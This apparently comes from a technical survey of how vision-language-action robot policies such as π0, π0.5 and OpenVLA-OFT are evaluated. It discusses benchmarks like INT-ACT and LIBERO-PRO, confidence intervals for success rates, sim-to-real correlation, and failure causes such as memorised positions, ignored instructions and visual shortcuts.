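Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, built a benchmark called INT-ACT to separate these errors. It has 50 tasks in SimplerEnv (also called SIMPLER), a simulator that imitates scenes from the real-robot dataset BridgeV2. Most tasks ask the robot to put one object on another, such as a carrot on a plate. To find new objects, Fang and colleagues went through every object in BridgeV2 and added items missing from it, including a Coke can, a keyboard and a wheel. "New" therefore means absent from BridgeV2, not from π0's private pretraining data. (Fei and colleagues' count of what INT-ACT varies leaves these new objects out.)

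Each policy attempts a task from 24 starting arrangements, with three random seeds for each, which makes 72 episodes. INT-ACT records three things:

- Intention: the gripper comes within five centimetres of the correct object at any moment.
- Grasp: the gripper grasps the correct object at any moment.
- Success: the robot completes the task.

The "correct object" is the one the robot has to pick up, not the destination. Fang and colleagues tested two versions of π0. One is the released policy, fine-tuned on BridgeV2. The other started from π0's VLM, PaliGemma, and trained on BridgeV2 alone. The table gives intention, grasp and success in percent:

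| Kind of novelty | π0, fine-tuned | π0, BridgeV2 alone |
|---|---|---|
| None (original tasks) | 99.0 / 77.8 / 47.6 | 100 / 87.2 / 68.1 |
| New object to pick up | 93.8 / 64.2 / 49.3 | 91.3 / 77.4 / 66.3 |
| New destination | 100 / 66.1 / 24.4 | 99.2 / 71.1 / 44.2 |
| New object and new destination | 84.7 / 56.9 / 21.5 | 91.3 / 88.2 / 75.7 |
| Known objects in a new pairing | 93.4 / 61.1 / 39.6 | 99.0 / 81.6 / 60.8 |
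| Different verb | 88.9 / 63.9 / 38.5 | 99.3 / 84.7 / 58.0 |
| Added negation ("not the ...") | 71.9 / 44.4 / 22.2 | 79.9 / 59.4 / 39.2 |
| Object described by its look | 95.5 / 56.3 / 43.1 | 99.0 / 69.1 / 61.5 |
| Irrelevant objects in the scene | 82.9 / 61.1 / 25.2 | 84.7 / 61.8 / 25.2 |
| Object named by a hint | 89.5 / 45.4 / 26.4 | 93.7 / 59.5 / 41.3 |
| Hint plus irrelevant objects | 38.9 / 17.2 / 10.6 | 55.0 / 26.9 / 14.7 |
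| Average | 84.5 / 54.4 / 30.4 | 89.5 / 66.7 / 48.9 |

The version without robot pretraining did better on average on all three measures. This does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because Fang and colleagues also matched that version's action format to BridgeV2, which improved its results. Two other VLM-based policies show a similar drop from intention to success. Magma averages 85.4 percent on intention and 21.6 percent on success, and SpatialVLA averages 69.6 and 21.5 percent. The larger version of Octo, which has no VLM, averages 41.5 percent on intention and 2.4 percent on success.

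Fang and colleagues call the drop an "intention-action gap". In their view, the VLM gives a policy a sound idea of what to do, but the policy often can't carry it out.

If they are right, helping a policy recognise new objects would achieve little. Fine-tuned π0 comes near a new object in 93.8 percent of episodes and succeeds in 49.3 percent, which is about 53 percent of the episodes in which it comes near. If a remedy always brought the gripper to the right object, and the additional episodes succeeded at the same rate, success would rise only from 49 to 53 percent. For the tasks with a hint and irrelevant objects, the same calculation gives a rise from 11 to 27 percent. Both estimates assume that a policy that comes near an object has recognised it.

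### Can nearing an object count as recognition?

Many of INT-ACT's scenes contain only the object to pick up and its destination. In these scenes, a policy could get a near-perfect intention score by always reaching for the object that isn't the destination. A high score therefore mainly shows that the policy can find something to grasp, not that it links the words "Coke can" to the can. Even so, a high score isn't automatic, since the two versions of Octo came near new objects in only 28.5 and 35.1 percent of episodes.

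Scenes with irrelevant objects are a better test because the policy has to choose between objects. The two versions of π0 came near the right object in 82.9 and 84.7 percent of these episodes, which is fairly good evidence that they can usually recognise objects with ordinary names. They did much worse when the instruction also replaced the object's name with a hint. Fine-tuned π0 often moved the wrong object when a toy rabbit was on the table and the instruction used "rabbit's favorite vegetables" instead of "carrot". Putting an orange next to a carton of orange juice confused every policy.

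Counting any moment within five centimetres is also lenient, because the gripper may pass the right object on its way to the wrong one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, instead recorded where the gripper first closed. In five LIBERO-Object tasks, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five of six policies closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's old position, where the other object now stood. The sixth, π0.5, reached the requested object in 42 of 200 episodes. That count was generous, because in two tasks the object had moved to a spot that π0.5 had learned to visit for a different task. Excluding those cases leaves 29.

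A policy that grasps the right object in its usual place may therefore not have recognised it. This is a serious problem for the porcelain-bowl tests, where the layout is the same as in training, but probably a smaller one for INT-ACT, which uses 24 arrangements per task.

Some near misses are also recognition errors. *GuidedVLA* (2026) describes π0 closing the gripper on empty space beside the target, and attributes this to π0's reliance on contrast and highlights to find the object. INT-ACT would count this as a correct intention followed by a failed movement.

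The intention measure also does not cover the destination. When the destination was new, fine-tuned π0 grasped the object in 66.1 percent of episodes and completed the task in 24.4 percent. After grasping the object, it may have failed to identify the destination or placed the object badly. The same ambiguity would arise with "Put the blue white porcelain bowl on the saucer", since a policy could pick up the correct bowl but fail to recognize the saucer. A fourth measure, whether the carried object comes near the right destination, would help distinguish these cases.

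The drop from intention to success is also at least as large on familiar tasks. For fine-tuned π0, it is 51 points on the original tasks and 45 with a new object to pick up. For the other version, it is 32 and 25. Much of the drop reflects how hard each task is. Fine-tuned π0 grasps the cube in 86 percent of episodes but stacks it in only 26 percent. It puts a Pepsi can, which is not in BridgeV2, on the plate in 44 percent of episodes, and a carrot in 36 percent. Fang and colleagues note that grasping and success depend more on which object it is than on whether it is new. INT-ACT is good evidence that these policies often fail in SimplerEnv after reaching the right object, but weak evidence that novelty mainly harms movement.

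Other tests show the opposite pattern, with more recognition errors than movement errors. *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (2025) scored recognition and execution separately in runs of 100 trials. On validation items, execution succeeded 92 to 95 percent of the time and recognition only 43 to 47 percent. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) ran 70 real-robot trials per method in dense clutter. Choosing the wrong object was the main cause of failure, and bad grasps were occasional. But in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, by Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), eight robotics experts reviewed 500 recordings of simulated household tasks, and failed grasps were the most common type of error. Those scenes were mostly uncluttered. The balance between the two kinds of error seems to depend heavily on how many objects the robot has to choose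 between.

### Finding the step that failed

*PACE-Bench* (Ly and Le, 2026) divides an episode into more steps: approach, contact, grasp, hold and placement. It assigns each failure to the first required step that the robot did not complete. In its tests, which used the same 380 starting scenes in LIBERO for each policy, π0.5 had a success rate of 97.4 percent, UniVLA 90.8 percent and OpenVLA 71.1 percent.

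Because the scenes match, only the episodes where one policy succeeds and the other fails contribute to the difference between them. For each step $k$, the contribution is

$$A_k = \frac{W_k - L_k}{N}.$$

Here $W_k$ is the number of episodes that the better policy completed while the other failed at step $k$, $L_k$ is the number where the reverse happened, and $N$ is the number of matched episodes. If every failure has a label, the contributions add up to the difference in success rate. Failures up to and including the grasp account for 60 percent of UniVLA's lead over OpenVLA. Placement accounts for nine episodes (36 percent) of π0.5's lead over UniVLA, which is only 25 episodes.

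The same calculation can compare a frozen policy with and without a remedy. If marking the target object helps by making it easier to recognise, the robot should approach it more often. Ly and Le caution that their labels describe behaviour, not its cause. A robot that never approaches the bowl may have misunderstood the word or gone to the bowl's old position.

Changing the instruction while keeping the scene fixed helps identify why a policy fails. *Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026) tested three policies on real robots with spatial instructions such as "place the smallest object in the bowl". The policies succeeded in 67.5 to 73.3 percent of trials when the pairing of description and object was familiar, and in 40.7 to 52.0 percent when it was new. In some of the scenes with new pairings, the policies were also given a direct instruction for the same movement, of a kind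 that had appeared in training. They then succeeded in 81.7 to 89.2 percent of trials, 28 to 40 points higher than with the spatial instruction in the same scenes. The policies could perform most of the movements, so the main problem was working out what the instruction referred to.

In a simulator, a program can read the position of every object and score each step exactly. On a real robot, a person or a model has to judge the recordings, and researchers increasingly use a VLM. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 recorded attempts. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. None exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success depends on small differences in contact. A VLM judge is therefore a poor choice for telling a near miss from a grasp.

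### How many episodes are enough?

A success rate measured over a limited number of episodes is partly luck. If a policy's true success rate is $p$ and it runs $n$ independent episodes, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The measured rate falls within about two standard errors of the true rate 95 percent of the time. At $p = 0.5$, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points for 50 episodes and 2.2 for 500, so the margins are about 14 and 4 points either way.

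The formula fails at the extremes, because it gives an error of zero for a policy that never succeeds. The Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for its own small samples, avoids this. For $k$ successes in $n$ episodes, with $z = 1.96$, it runs from $c - h$ to $c + h$, where

$$c = \frac{k + z^2/2}{n + z^2}, \qquad h = \frac{z}{n + z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}.$$

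This gives the following 95 percent intervals:

| Measured success rate | 50 episodes | 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 to 7.1 | 0 to 0.8 |
| 50% | 36.6 to 63.4 | 45.6 to 54.4 |
| 90% | 78.6 to 95.7 | 87.1 to 92.3 |
| 98% | 89.5 to 99.6 | 96.4 to 98.9 |

A comparison between two systems has more error than a single score because both success rates are uncertain. When the rates are near 50 percent, they must differ by about 20 points after 50 episodes each, or 6 points after 500, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Near 90 percent, the thresholds are about 12 and 4 points. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 episodes per task to detect differences below 10 points. For a single task near 50 percent, 100 episodes is too few, because the threshold would be about 14 points.

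On the porcelain-bowl task, with 50 episodes per policy, OpenVLA's 52 percent is clearly lower than the other policies' 88, 92 and 98 percent, which are too close to rank. The averages for the whole Hard level come from 500 episodes per policy. π0's 60.0 percent is reliably higher than OpenVLA-OFT's 47.4 percent, but OpenVLA-OFT's 1.6-point lead over π0-FAST could be due to chance.

These margins apply only to the ten tasks in the test, not to unfamiliar objects in general. Because OpenVLA-OFT's scores on the Hard tasks are either high or close to zero, ten different tasks could have produced a very different average. If the ten are a random sample of possible tasks, the standard error of the 47.4 average is about 15 points instead of 2. Adding objects would reduce this error, but running more episodes with the same objects would hardly change it.

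Repeating the same starting scenes has a similar limit. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) notes that LIBERO supplies 50 fixed initial states per task. Running them with three seeds gives 150 episodes but only 50 scenes. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) therefore describes the spread between its three runs as replay variation, not the sampling error of a success rate. INT-ACT's 72 episodes per task likewise cover only 24 arrangements.

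Matched scenes make comparisons more sensitive. Suppose a frozen policy attempts the same 50 scenes with and without a remedy. The remedy turns 12 failures into successes and two successes into failures, a gain of 20 percentage points. If the remedy had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3 percent of the time. With two unmatched sets of 50 episodes and success rates of 50 and 70 percent, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) finds that experimenters need fewer runs when they score partial progress instead of only success or failure and use tests that let them stop early.

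Rerunning the same policy shows how much noise remains. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reran OpenVLA-OFT on all four LIBERO suites, and every score was within 1.1 points of the published one. Rasouli and colleagues reran a released policy in the BEHAVIOR-1K household simulator and found differences of more than 27 percent on three of 50 tasks. They suspect that small variations in the simulator's rendering are the cause. With only ten trials per task, a few differences of that size are not surprising.

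A remedy that involves further training adds another source of chance, because repeating the same training produces a different policy. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) trained two designs with five random seeds each and tested them on LIBERO-Plus. Each design's scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.5 points, but one design beat the other with every seed, by 1.1 points on average. That consistency makes the lead credible, though a lead that small would be unconvincing from a single pair of runs.

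Many papers don't report enough for such calculations. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robot hands (Abuelsamen, 2026), found that only 70 of 113 papers gave the number of trials behind a success rate.

### The share of the gap recovered

A remedy for unfamiliar objects should bring a policy's performance back towards its level on familiar ones. One way to express this is the share of the gap recovered:

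$$R = \frac{A_{\text{out}} - U_{\text{out}}}{U_{\text{in}} - U_{\text{out}}}.$$

$U_{\text{in}}$ is the unaided policy's success rate inside its training distribution, $U_{\text{out}}$ is its rate outside, and $A_{\text{out}}$ is the aided policy's rate outside. $R$ is the share of the lost success rate that a remedy recovers. If a policy scores 95 percent on familiar objects, 45 percent on unfamiliar ones, and 70 percent on unfamiliar ones with the remedy, the remedy recovers 25 of the 50 lost percentage points, so $R$ is 50 percent. Relative robustness instead measures how much performance a policy keeps when the task changes.

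A weak baseline makes $R$ look better. Suppose two remedies both reach 70 percent on the Hard level, one built on OpenVLA and one on OpenVLA-OFT. Taking their LIBERO-Goal scores as $U_{\text{in}}$, the results would be

$$R_{\text{OpenVLA}} = \frac{70 - 32.0}{79.2 - 32.0} \approx 81\%, \qquad R_{\text{OFT}} = \frac{70 - 47.4}{97.9 - 47.4} \approx 45\%.$$

The final performance is identical, but the remedy built on the weaker policy seems almost twice as effective. OpenVLA starts lower, so it has more to gain, and its score on familiar tasks sets an easier target. Some of the gain could also come from general improvements that would help with familiar objects too. A tester can check this by running the aided policy on the familiar tasks. If its score there rises by 15 points, the remedy is not only fixing a problem with unfamiliar objects. $R$ should therefore appear next to the raw success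 rates, including those of the strongest unaided policy.

$R$ is also noisier than the rates used to calculate it. In the example with rates of 95, 45 and 70 percent, assuming independent episodes, the 95 percent confidence margin on $R$ is about 9 points either way with 500 episodes per condition and about 30 points with 50. When the original gap is small, the denominator is close to zero and $R$ becomes meaningless, as it would for the Easy level, where most policies lost nothing.

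The formula also works for intermediate steps. If a remedy recovers 80 percent of the drop in correct object choices but only 20 percent of the drop in task success, the remaining problem is probably in the grasp or the placement.

### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

Researchers usually answer this by testing several policies both in simulation and on real robots, then calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. Pearson's $r$ measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's $\rho$ measures how well the two rankings agree. Both can reach their maximum of 1 even when the simulated success rates differ from the real ones.

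*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with a real robot, using five policies and nine tabletop tasks. It reports these correlations, averaged over changes to the image, the layout, the instruction and the object:

| Simulator | Pearson's $r$ | Spearman's $\rho$ | $r$ for unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.400 | not tested |
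| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.575 | 0.814 |
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.700 | 0.882 |

The real scores come from only five runs for each policy, task and kind of change. With five policies, even a rank correlation of 0.9 on a single kind of change could easily arise by chance.

Unseen objects harmed the real policies most, more than layout changes did. REALM reproduced this order. In VLA-Arena, which runs on the same physics engine as LIBERO, layout changes did the most harm, and new objects did less than they had to the real policies. Tests built on LIBERO may have the same bias, though nobody seems to have checked.

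Fine-tuning the policies on a little simulated data raised REALM's average $r$ to 0.878. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the pattern of weaknesses became less realistic than without fine-tuning, perhaps because the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks. Standard LIBERO supplies 50 demonstrations per task.

Several papers report higher correlations for their simulators, but on narrower evidence. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports an $r$ of 0.91 over three tasks and four policies. *Toward Visually Realistic Simulation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.92 for its simulator, VISER, combining 0.999 for Octo on four tasks with 0.850 for OpenVLA on five. With five tasks, the 95 percent interval around 0.850 runs from about −0.1 to 0.99. On the same tasks, SIMPLER's correlation was 0.886 for Octo and −0.271 for OpenVLA, so how reliable a simulator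 seems can depend heavily on the policy tested.

Rankings are often easier to predict than absolute scores. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) replaces the physics engine with a video model that generates what the robot's cameras would see. The simulator ranked eight versions of a policy accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low.

The way a simulator renders a scene can make a policy seem to have a movement problem. Zhu and colleagues found that a policy put a spoon on a towel in 42 percent of real trials, 49 percent of simulated trials with soft shadows and 12 percent of simulated trials without shadows. In another test, the policy always grasped an eggplant, but it put the eggplant in a pot in 90 percent of trials when the pot had highlights and 10 percent when it had none. SimplerEnv pastes simulated objects onto a photograph, which leaves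 out shadows. Part of the "intention-action gap" in INT-ACT could therefore come from the simulator's images.

LIBERO also lacks soft shadows and realistic highlights, and Zhu and colleagues list it among the benchmarks without a validated correlation with real performance. Its scores are still useful for comparing a policy with and without a remedy in the same simulated scenes. Estimating a real success rate requires at least some real trials, and Navasardyan and colleagues point out that the usual 20 to 30 are too few to tell most policies apart. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) looks for a way to combine many simulated runs with a few real ones and still obtain a valid confidence interval for the real success rate.

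## Finding the cause of the failure

Step-by-step scoring can show that the gripper never approached the Moutai bottle, but not why. Testers look for the cause by changing one thing, such as the object's position, and checking whether the robot's movement changes with it. Results from many of these tests have a second possible explanation, and some well-known ones are weaker evidence than they first appear.

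### Memorised positions

In LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues altered tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they put alphabet soup where the salad dressing had been, the robot picked up the soup. When they took the salad dressing away, the gripper closed on the empty spot. When they moved a target, the arm still went towards the target's old position. They conclude that the policies replay memorized movements.

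The swap and the removal don't establish this. In both, the instruction names an object that isn't there, and even a policy that searches for the salad dressing must output some movement. Zhou and colleagues also present them as single examples, without success rates. Moving the target is a better test because the robot can still carry out the instruction. For OpenVLA and π0, success falls to zero once the target moves more than 0.2 units, about 20 centimetres. π0.5 sometimes succeeds up to roughly 0.4 units. Twenty centimetres is about four times the width of the square in which LIBERO places a bowl during training, so the collapse shows that the policies extrapolate badly but doesn't prove that they follow a fixed path.

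In the full benchmark, with 50 episodes per task, OpenVLA and π0 never succeed on LIBERO-Goal tasks with moved objects, while π0.5 has a success rate of 0.38. π0.5 must therefore get some information about position from the image, unless it succeeds by going to places it learned for other tasks, which explained some successes when Zhang and colleagues swapped objects in LIBERO-Object. Fei and colleagues found a similar pattern in LIBERO-Plus. Extra objects barely affected π0 and π0-FAST, but moving the target lowered their success considerably.

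These tests use policies that other people trained. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) trained their own in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, which let them control how much an object's position revealed about which object it was. They put an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker on a simulated table and told the robot to grasp one of them. At the easiest level, each object stayed within its own region of 4 by 6 centimetres, much as in LIBERO. They then enlarged the regions until any object could be anywhere in an area of 35 by 50 centimetres.

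In a separate test, they kept the regions small but let each object appear in only three of the five during training. They then tested it in the other two. The policy had seen every object and every region, but not those pairings. The results, in percent of 100 episodes, are mostly for SmolVLA, a policy with 450 million parameters:

| Policy and placement | Grasps the right object | Grasps any object | Ends within 5 cm of the right object |
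|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, 4 × 6 cm regions | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| SmolVLA, 8 × 12 cm regions | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| SmolVLA, 12 × 16 cm regions | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| SmolVLA, anywhere | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| π0.5, 12 × 16 cm regions | 10 | 11 | 60 |
| π0.5, anywhere | 6 | 15 | 16 |
| SmolVLA, familiar pairings | 44 | 57 | 100 |
| SmolVLA, new pairings | 0 | 31 | 2 |

The new pairings are strong evidence that the policy had not learned to find an object by its appearance. The regions were no harder to reach than before, yet the arm almost never ended near the right object. Each object had three possible regions in training, and the arm reached the correct one every time, so it wasn't going to one fixed spot per word. Perhaps the policy had learned to recognise whole arrangements of objects.

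The results for objects placed anywhere are harder to interpret. Much of the problem must be movement, although Emukpere and colleagues attribute the failures to choosing the wrong object. The policies rarely grasped anything, and SmolVLA succeeded in only 15 percent of episodes even with a single object on the table, when it had no choice to make. More data did not help SmolVLA, whose success rate went from 2 to 1 percent when demonstrations rose from 10,000 to 100,000. π0.5's low scores may partly reflect its training, since Emukpere and colleagues updated only its action expert and left the VLM frozen.

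Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, looked for memorised positions inside the policies. They recorded π0.5's internal activations during one task, then gave it a different scene and instruction while overwriting its action expert's activations with the recorded ones. The resulting movements resembled the recorded task more than the new one 99.6 percent of the time. They repeated this on a real arm after moving the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its place in the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded place and closed on empty air or whatever block was there.

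Grant and colleagues' experiment shows that the late layers encode a destination as coordinates, but those coordinates can come from the current image. They go too far in inferring that the policy ties its movements to coordinates rather than to objects, and that this explains the failures in LIBERO-PRO. They overwrote what appear to be the last two of the expert's 18 layers, at every action position and every step, which leaves little of the network to respond to the new scene. Almost any policy would probably repeat its recorded movement under those conditions, however well it could see. Without the overwriting, the real arm went to the displaced object.

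A remembered position could also explain successes with the porcelain bowl, which stands in its usual place. This explanation fits LIBERO-PRO's averages over all four suites, which *Leap-VLA* reproduces and in which π0.5 scores 96.0 percent when an object's colour, texture or size changes but 20.8 percent when its position changes. A tester could check by moving the porcelain bowl ten centimetres, then repeating the test with the original black bowl. If success falls equally for both, the porcelain pattern isn't the problem.

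### Ignored instructions

OpenVLA-OFT does about as well on LIBERO-Object with a blank instruction as with the real one. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with nonsense strings such as "xxx", the robot fetched the salad dressing as usual. These results show only that a policy doesn't need the words to do the scene's usual task. They don't show that it would disregard a clear request, because the usual task is a reasonable guess when the instruction has no usable words.

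It is more revealing to ask the robot for something else in the same scene. Fei and colleagues replaced the target in LIBERO-Object instructions with another object on the table. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually carried out the original task. For example, it put the alphabet soup in the basket when told to put the butter there.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured how often this happens. (They are a different team from the one behind INT-ACT.) Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, gives policies 50 new but feasible instructions in LIBERO's scenes and records which task the robot completes:

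| Policy | Completes the instructed task | Completes the original training task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

A policy might interpret the new instruction correctly and still fail, because no demonstration showed the required movement in that scene. To test this, Fang and colleagues took 15 LIBERO-CF tasks and removed the object that the robot had learned to handle in each scene, leaving the instructions unchanged. Average success across the three policies rose from 20 to 40 percent, and the share of episodes in which the gripper touched the right object rose from 39.0 to 64.4 percent. Some of the extra touches could be accidental, since there were fewer objects on the table, but a robot is unlikely to complete a task by accident. In many of the original failures, then, the policy could perform the required movement, but the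 presence of the familiar object caused it to fail.

π0.5 also seems to miss the meaning of simple words. Grant and colleagues put "do not" in front of its instructions, and it completed the forbidden task in 96.7 percent of 30 episodes.

All this seems to contradict the results for renamed objects. On the Hard level of Zhao and colleagues' test, OpenVLA-OFT averaged 92.4 percent when every object kept its noun and 2.4 percent when a noun changed. A policy that ignored language would not be affected when "plate" became "saucer". The contradiction disappears when the scores are split by LIBERO suite:

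| Policy and condition | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, normal instruction | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, reworded instruction | 80.5 | 99.0 | 53.2 | 87.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no instruction | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| π0.5, no instruction | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |
| π0, no instruction | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |
| QwenGR00T, trained and tested without instructions | 90.2 | 99.6 | 9.8 | 86.0 |

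The scores for reworded instructions come from Fei and colleagues, and Fang and colleagues tested the three policies without instructions. The last row comes from *LangForce*, in which Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter policy on images alone before developing a method to make policies use language more.

Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with an inequality from information theory:

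$$I(\ell; a \mid o) \le H(\ell \mid o).$$

The left side is how much the instruction $\ell$ and the action $a$ reveal about each other once the image $o$ is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is, given the image. In LIBERO-Object, each scene has only one task, so the right side is zero and training does not reward using the instruction. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene. If they are equally common, the right side is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, and only the instruction can supply that information. A policy that always did the same task would succeed 10 percent of the time, which is close to what most of these policies score without instructions.

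The Hard level's printed tasks come from LIBERO-Goal, where a policy has to use the instruction. But it only has to tell ten sentences apart, and none of them contains "saucer". Both sets of results are therefore consistent with a policy that uses words only as much as it needs to tell its training tasks apart. Such a policy can ignore the instruction in one scene and depend on its exact wording in another. Fei and colleagues recorded a possible example, in which the robot went for the cookies when the instruction called the target a "dark-colored dish".

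Fei and colleagues report that blank instructions caused a large drop only on LIBERO-Long, which conflicts with the table. In a separate run, Grant and colleagues measured 12 percent for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Goal, which agrees with the table, so the conflict probably comes from something in Fei and colleagues' set-up.

Failure on a blank instruction isn't evidence that a policy understands instructions, either. Grant and colleagues found that SmolVLA's success rate on LIBERO-Object fell from 89.2 percent to zero over 500 episodes when the instruction was blank, although the scene alone identifies the task. The policy had never trained on an empty instruction, and the unfamiliar input may have caused the failure. A better test of understanding is a clear request for a different object, in a scene where the policy has learned several tasks.

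### Visual shortcuts

A policy can also link its actions to parts of the image that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose one laboratory films from the left and records only robots picking up cans, while another films from the right and records only robots moving spoons. In the combined data, the camera angle predicts the task perfectly, so a policy trained on that data could pick up a can whenever it sees a table from the left, whatever the instruction.

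Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that this happens with Open X-Embodiment, the robot data collection used to pretrain OpenVLA. They told three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset. All three instead tried to pick up a Coke can, a task that appears only in a different sub-dataset.

To see why, they examined 27 sub-datasets. They turned the first image of each episode into a list of numbers with pretrained vision networks and calculated

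$$S_{\text{diversity}} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-t\lVert x-y\rVert^2}\right]},$$

where $x$ and $y$ are two images drawn at random from the same sub-dataset and $t$ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. The score is high when most pairs look different. Every robot sub-dataset scored far below ordinary image collections. Even DROID, which its developers designed to be varied, was several orders of magnitude lower. The sub-datasets also formed separate clusters with little overlap, whereas ordinary image collections mixed together.

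Xing and colleagues then show mathematically how narrow, separate sub-datasets create false correlations. Let $u$ be something that matters to the task, such as the object's position, and $v$ something that doesn't, such as the camera angle. Within each sub-dataset the two are independent. If two equally large sub-datasets have no values of $u$ or $v$ in common, then over the combined data

$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4},$$

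where $C$ adds up the entropies of $u$ and $v$ inside both sub-datasets, in bits. With one position and one camera angle in each, $C$ is 0 and $\bar{I}$ is 1, so the angle predicts the position completely. With four equally common positions and four angles in each, every entropy is 2 bits, $C$ is 8 and $\bar{I}$ falls to one third.

This makes variety look more effective than it is. $I(u,v)$ itself stays at exactly one bit because any camera angle still reveals which sub-dataset an image came from. Variety makes the shortcut harder to learn and less useful for predicting the exact position, but doesn't remove it. Overlap removes the shortcut if both sub-datasets contain the same angles or the same positions in about equal proportions.

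Controlled experiments in LIBERO-Spatial support the theory. Xing and colleagues trained policies on two groups of demonstrations, each with its own object positions and range of camera angles, and then tested them with the pairings reversed. When the ranges were narrow and far apart, the policies did the task paired with the camera angle in training and never succeeded. Widening the ranges or bringing them closer together produced some successes, even for π0, which had already trained on large robot datasets. But when the number of camera angles rose from two to ten and each task had its own angle, so that the angle identified the task, the success rate of a small VLA policy called MiniVLA fell to zero.

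Xing and colleagues also fine-tuned π0 on a real robot with two objects, each filmed from a different camera. With the cameras switched, it succeeded 20 percent of the time. Adding demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both cameras, raised this to 75 percent and eliminated the tendency to follow the camera. The overlap in camera angles probably mattered, not just the amount of data, because generating artificial views of the original demonstrations raised success to 55 percent without a new object. They acknowledge that they haven't identified which shortcuts policies learn from the full Open X-Embodiment collection.

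Lian and colleagues trained the same type of policy with and without instructions on real-robot data from BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two of the collection's larger sub-datasets. The image-only policy reached a training loss of 0.13, against 0.08 with instructions. It scored close to zero in SimplerEnv, while the policy with instructions averaged 55.2 percent. In RoboCasa, a simulator where the test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, the image-only policy scored 44.6 percent, only slightly below the 47.8 percent with instructions.

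Lian and colleagues take this as evidence that policies can fit their training data from cues such as lighting and background. The similarity in loss is easy to overstate, since 0.13 is about 60 percent higher than 0.08. The SimplerEnv result is more informative. Its four tasks use different objects, so a policy that recognised a carrot and a plate could infer the task without an instruction. The image-only policy evidently hadn't learned to do this in a way that transferred to the simulator. The ordinary policy scored 55.2 percent, so it doesn't rely only on cues such as lighting and background. The experiment shows that the data contain these shortcuts, but not how much a normally trained policy uses them.

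The background and the camera angle are unlikely to have caused the failure with the saucer. The ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share one scene and one set of cameras, so the policy can't use either to identify the task.

### Missing refusals

Demonstrations normally don't include cases where the object named in the instruction is missing and the robot stays still. *Leap-VLA* tests how policies respond to instructions that name absent objects. A policy trained only on successes moved other objects in essentially every trial, for example by grasping an unrelated plate or knocking over a bottle. This finding is based on watching recordings, because the developers did not run their motion measurements on that policy.

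The developers then added 240 training episodes in which the instruction named at least one absent object and the correct action was to stay still. These required no new recordings, because they combined existing LIBERO-Goal scenes with instructions from other suites. The robot still moved in about 41 percent of video frames when an object was missing. Movement fell to 0 percent after the developers added more feasible episodes and trained the VLM to describe the scene and judge whether the instruction matched it. The policy also completed all 20 feasible test episodes. This kind of network can therefore learn to notice a missing object, and the original failure probably came from a lack of suitable examples.

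An early version of the feasibility judgement also learned a shortcut. Its training data paired every impossible instruction with a LIBERO-Goal scene and every feasible one with some other scene, so it learned to reject LIBERO-Goal scenes and blocked all the feasible tasks in them. Adding feasible instructions for those scenes fixed this. The final version rejected 166 of 180 impossible instructions and accepted all 20 feasible ones.

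The evidence covers one family of policies, and a motionless robot is only a rough sign of understanding. The evidence is also of little use for predicting how policies handle unfamiliar names. If the instruction is "put the moutai on the rack", for example, the bottle is present but the policy may not connect the word to it. A policy that has learned to stop when it can't find the named object might stop here too. Stopping would be safer than grasping something else, but the success rate would still be zero.

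When a policy doesn't refuse instructions it can't follow, its other failures are also harder to diagnose. A policy that doesn't recognise "moutai" and one that recognises it but reaches for a familiar object may both grasp the wrong thing equally smoothly. The movement alone doesn't show whether the policy identified the object named in the instruction.

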